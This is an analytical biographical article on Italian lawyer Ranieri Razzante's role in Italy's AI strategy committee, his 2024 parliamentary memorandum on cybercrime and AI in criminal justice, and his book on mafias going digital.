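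The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) made the 9 November announcement. Its *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023) lists thirteen committee members. Gianluigi Greco, the coordinator, is a professor of computer science at the University of Calabria and was then president of the Italian association for AI. Most of the others also came from science and engineering: Viviana Acquaviva, Guido Boella, Virginio Cantoni, Maria Chiara Carrozza, Rita Cucchiara, Agostino La Bella and Silvestro Micera. Paolo Benanti advised Pope Francis on AI, Giuliano Noci taught business strategy, and Marco Camisani Calzolari was a science communicator. The only members from the law were Razzante and Edoardo Carlo Raffiotta, a constitutional lawyer. A fourteenth member, Antonio Teti, who writes on cyber-espionage, had joined by July 2024.

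AgID did not explain why the government chose any particular member. Razzante's knowledge of anti-money-laundering law may have been useful. The European Union's AI Act, then under negotiation, scales a firm's duties to the risk its system poses, and anti-money-laundering law had worked that way for years. Razzante had taught banks to turn such rules into procedures, so he might have been able to tell the committee where firms struggle. No known source gives this as the reason for his appointment.

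Under AgID's *Determinazione direttoriale* of 7 November 2023, a technical secretariat of nineteen people supported the committee. It took the minutes, prepared the documents and could propose its own ideas at meetings. It also had until 31 January 2024 to draw up the final document summarising the committee's work, so a member whose argument was accepted may not have written the resulting text.

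### Security in the 2024–2026 strategy

The full strategy, AgID's *Strategia Italiana per l’Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026*, came out on 22 July 2024, as the Senate was starting hearings on a national AI bill. It is mainly about growth. Italy ranked seventh in the world for AI publications in 2022, but only 15 per cent of its small and medium-sized firms had started an AI pilot project that year. The committee wanted to close this gap and reduce Italy's dependence on systems built abroad.

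The committee grouped its proposals into four areas. In research, it wanted Italian-language models and a hiring plan to keep young scientists in the country. For public administration, it proposed guidelines for buying and building AI systems. For business, it proposed local "facilitators" to connect small manufacturers with software companies. For training, it proposed AI teaching from primary school to the doctorate. A foundation under the Prime Minister's office would run the programme and keep a national register of datasets and models.

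Security and defence come up in several places, though they have no chapter of their own. In its opening vision, the committee describes AI as decisive for national security and defence. Its list of priority fields includes privacy and personal safety, with a reference to defence and national cybersecurity. The subjects it suggests for small interdisciplinary research projects include national security, deepfakes and online disinformation. The committee also says that public bodies building their own AI should take account of the country's needs in critical sectors such as energy, defence and intelligence.

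The most concrete passage is in the action on international research, where the committee proposed two-year projects, each with at least one foreign partner, on several subjects. One subject was systems that watch network traffic for anomalies, recognise the signs of an imminent attack and respond automatically.

None of these passages concerns money laundering or the mafia. Crime is also missing from the six main risks the committee discusses, because it chose to examine what could go wrong with its own plan rather than the general dangers of AI. Italy might do too little, import foreign values along with foreign models, or add national rules on top of the European ones. Workers might lose their jobs, poorer regions might fall further behind, and the strategy might fail.

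No known source identifies Razzante's own contribution. In AgID's announcement of the full text, *Pubblicato il documento completo della Strategia Italiana per l’Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* (2024), Butti thanks all the experts together. The passage on detecting cyberattacks fits Razzante's interests, but it fits Teti's equally well, and a computer scientist could easily have proposed it. The secretariat's minutes might show what Razzante contributed if the government released them.

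### The memorandum to the Chamber of Deputies

Razzante's own views are easier to find in *Audizione del Prof. Ranieri Razzante nell’ambito dell’esame del disegno di legge A1717*, an eleven-page memorandum of 8 April 2024 that he signed alone. He wrote it at the invitation of the Chamber's constitutional affairs and justice committees, which were examining a bill on national cybersecurity and computer crime (A.C. 1717). He signed as director of CRST and as a teacher of cybersecurity in Naples and of "cybercrime and homeland security" in Perugia. He did not mention the AI committee, so the memorandum does not represent its views.

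Razzante begins with what he calls "cybermafias" and describes three ways in which organised crime and computer crime overlap. A traditional mafia may itself use the internet to send protected messages or hide its profits. It may also hire specialists who sell false identities, spying software or access to other people's computers. Other groups exist only online, where they commit fraud and sell their services to other criminals, including terrorists. He points out that these groups fall outside the traditional definitions of organised crime. This is a legal difficulty in Italy, where the mafia offence depends on the fear a group inspires, which is hard to prove when its members know each other only by username.

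In his memorandum on computer crime, Razzante writes that mafias use TikTok, Instagram and WhatsApp to impress and recruit young people. His main remedy is education, which he says is still the best investment against the mafias, especially where many children are poor. He gives the deputies no cases or figures to support any of this.

He is more cautious about cyberterrorism. He acknowledges that experts disagree about whether it has ever happened, and notes that Italian criminal law has no single offence that covers it. He expects terrorists to make more use of deepfakes and conversational AI for propaganda, virtual training camps, and remote-controlled drones. These are mostly forecasts, and the present-day evidence he offers is signs that terrorists have experimented with NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, to raise money. He also warns Parliament against creating a loosely worded offence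 to deal with an ill-defined threat, since the constitution requires the law to define crimes precisely.

### AI in the courtroom

The longest part of the memorandum is about AI in criminal justice. Razzante thinks it would be unreasonable to do without it. Police could map where crimes are likely, and judges could use predictive tools to estimate whether someone will reoffend. For example, a judge deciding whether to suspend a young man's sentence might receive a score based on thousands of earlier offenders. Razzante thinks this could make criminal judgments more precise, at a time when many Italians find them hard to predict.

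He then lists serious reasons for worry. The score describes people who resemble the young man, while the constitution makes criminal responsibility personal. His lawyer may be unable to find out how the software reached its result, and someone may have tampered with the data. Razzante also raises the right to silence, because an algorithm can infer from other data what a defendant has chosen not to reveal, and the court then hears it.

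His argument about equality is weaker. He writes that algorithms are unequal because they do not fully consider risk factors such as age, sex, address and social background. Critics of these tools more often object that the software does use such factors, or proxies for them, and so rates people as worse risks because of where they live. Adding more of the same data would not answer that objection.

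Razzante does not really resolve the conflict between the benefits and the risks. He asks for accessible, transparent algorithms and wants humans to stay in charge, but he sets no test that a tool must pass before a judge can rely on it.

He also misstates parts of the AI Act. He says it entered into force on 13 March 2024, but that was the day the European Parliament approved it; it entered into force on 1 August. He says Article 26 excludes applications that threaten fundamental rights, but that article sets duties for those who use high-risk systems, and the prohibitions are in Article 5. He correctly quotes the safeguard that matters most to investigators. Police who use AI to find a suspect in recorded footage must obtain authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

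### Who is responsible

Razzante uses "attribution" mostly in the legal sense of deciding who should answer for a crime, rather than the cybersecurity sense of identifying who carried out an attack. His example is a self-driving car that injures someone through negligence. He says the fault might lie with the designer of the algorithm, the programmer who applied it, the manufacturer, the person in the seat or even the computer.

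Razzante sets out several possible solutions. Courts could keep looking for a person who was personally at fault, as the constitution seems to require. They could hold the manufacturer liable for a "programming fault" because its machine caused the harm. Parliament could also create something new, such as an artificial legal personality for the machine. He compares this to Decree 231/2001, the company-liability law, since a company is not a human being either.

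The comparison shows that the law can be flexible, but it has limits. A fine hurts a company because it has money and owners who care about it. A car has neither, so punishing it would change nobody's behaviour unless someone else paid. Razzante does not choose among the solutions, but he says he would tidy up the existing law and leave the offences in the criminal code largely unchanged.

His practical proposals are more modest. He suggests a permanent technical consultant in the courts to help the judge and the parties with computer evidence, perhaps with its own professional register. Italian courts already keep lists of experts, so the change would be having one always available. He also asks Parliament to reconsider intercepted conversations, since AI can alter or fabricate recordings. A prosecutor relying entirely on one recorded call would then need some way to show that the voice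 is genuine. Finally, he wants the bill to cover both protecting AI systems from attack and using AI to defend against attacks.

In all of this, Razzante treats AI as a tool that people use. He does not discuss whether advanced systems could escape human control, and he writes that technology will never fully replace human qualities.

Parliament passed the bill in June 2024 as Law 90/2024. It is unknown whether the memorandum affected the bill, and any influence would be hard to trace because Razzante raised questions and suggested directions but drafted no amendments.

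### A book on the criminal algorithm

Razzante returned to the mafias that November in a book with Pierguido Iezzi, a cybersecurity entrepreneur. Iezzi and Razzante's *Algoritmo criminale* (2024) has a subtitle that translates as "How mafia, cyber and AI are rewriting the rules of the game". (*L'algoritmo dell'uguaglianza* is by Ruben Razzante, the different author whom IntelligentIA interviewed in *Algoritmi, diritti e democrazia* (2025).)

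According to the book's synopsis, organised crime has quickly adopted digital technology and earns billions from it. The 'ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria, and Nigerian groups now commit fraud and launder money online. The authors call this "Mafia 4.0" and want investigators to combine financial inquiries with advanced technical skills, which are roughly the two authors' own fields. The synopsis mentions cryptocurrencies and ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, but not AI.

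The book's presentation on 16 December 2024 shows how well connected Razzante was. The event, "Criminal algorithms: AI, mafias and the web", was held at Palazzo San Macuto, a Chamber of Deputies building in Rome. The programme, Camera dei Deputati's *Algoritmi criminali* (2024), lists the chair of the Parliamentary Anti-Mafia Commission, Chiara Colosimo, and the head of the postal police, which investigates computer crime. Anti-mafia prosecutors and the commanders of specialist units of the Carabinieri and the Guardia di Finanza were also due to speak. Three deputies from Forza Italia, a party in the governing coalition, were to welcome the guests, who registered through an address belonging to Razzante's company, IUS Consulting. A note on the programme makes the organisers and speakers solely responsible for the opinions expressed. The event is evidence that senior officials were interested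 in the subject, but lending a room did not mean that Parliament endorsed the book.

Later remarks by Antonio Ardituro, of the national anti-mafia prosecutor's office, support part of the book's argument. *Hacker ai vertici e proxy stranieri* (Piccioli, 2026) reports that, at a security festival in Cagliari in September 2026, he described digital skills as a route to command within the mafias and called for a cyber strategy and a new kind of professional to carry it out. Decode39's *Italy's mafias are entering the cyber age* (2026) adds that he saw gaps in Italy's ability to investigate such groups, and that he also saw links to Russia, China and Iran.

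Ardituro sees the case files, so his speech is good evidence that mafias have gone digital. It is much weaker evidence for the "AI" in the subtitle. A clan that promotes its best hacker may well use AI, but reports of the speech centre on cyber skills and money laundering. Showing that AI is rewriting the rules would require cases in which a mafia used AI to do something it could not have done, or not as cheaply, without it.

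### A lecture for the Defence Ministry

On 24 March 2025 Razzante gave a lecture on organised crime and the web for the Defence Ministry, as part of a series on "the national system and security". It is his only defence assignment in these years for which there is an official document. Razzante lists an earlier lecture, on preventing money laundering, under the same series title in March 2020. He gave it to much the same audience, at the ministry's institute for advanced defence studies.

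Razzante's *Dichiarazione ai sensi del D.lgs 14 marzo 2013, n. 33* (2025), a transparency form for the 2025 lecture, conflicts with his CV. On the form, he gave his teaching at Bologna as his main post and ticked the box for having no other posts or professional activities, but his CV of the same month lists him as the current president of AIRA and of IUS Consulting. He may have understood the question narrowly, or the CV may have been out of date, since the newest entries in its lists of publications and lectures are from spring 2021. For the same reason, little can be concluded from the fact that the profile at the top of the CV mentions neither AI nor the 2023 committee.

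### The AI law and the next committee

Italy's AI law, Law 132/2025, dates from 23 September 2025. A few weeks later, in Marcello Astorri's interview *Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale*, Butti said that much of the strategy committee's work went into the bill. He said the law covers security, defence and criminal liability, punishes people who circulate abusive deepfakes, and sets aside a billion euros, mainly for young Italian companies. AgID and the national cybersecurity agency share supervision.

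Butti's claim is plausible, although he had set up the committee and had every reason to praise it. The committee had asked for public money for start-ups, and the law provides it. But the committee had also warned against adding national rules to the AI Act and preferred simple guidelines, so the law is further from its advice on that point. The parts of the law closest to Razzante's memorandum are those on criminal liability and security, but Butti was speaking of the committee as a whole and named no member, and many other people were working on the same questions.

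Under the new law, the government must approve a national AI strategy at least every two years, after consulting the defence minister on systems with both civilian and military uses. The Prime Minister's office (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri) therefore set up a new committee for the 2026–2028 strategy by a decree of 6 May 2026. Its thirteen members work without pay and under official secrecy. Their work ends by 31 January 2027 unless the undersecretary reactivates the group.

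Greco is again the coordinator, and Benanti, Camisani Calzolari, Noci and Raffiotta also return. Razzante and eight others from the earlier committee are not on the list, so his absence need not reflect a judgement on him. Ministries now nominate some of the members, including Barbara Caputo for defence, and the new presidents of the national research council and the AI association also have seats. The decree allows the government to add members later.
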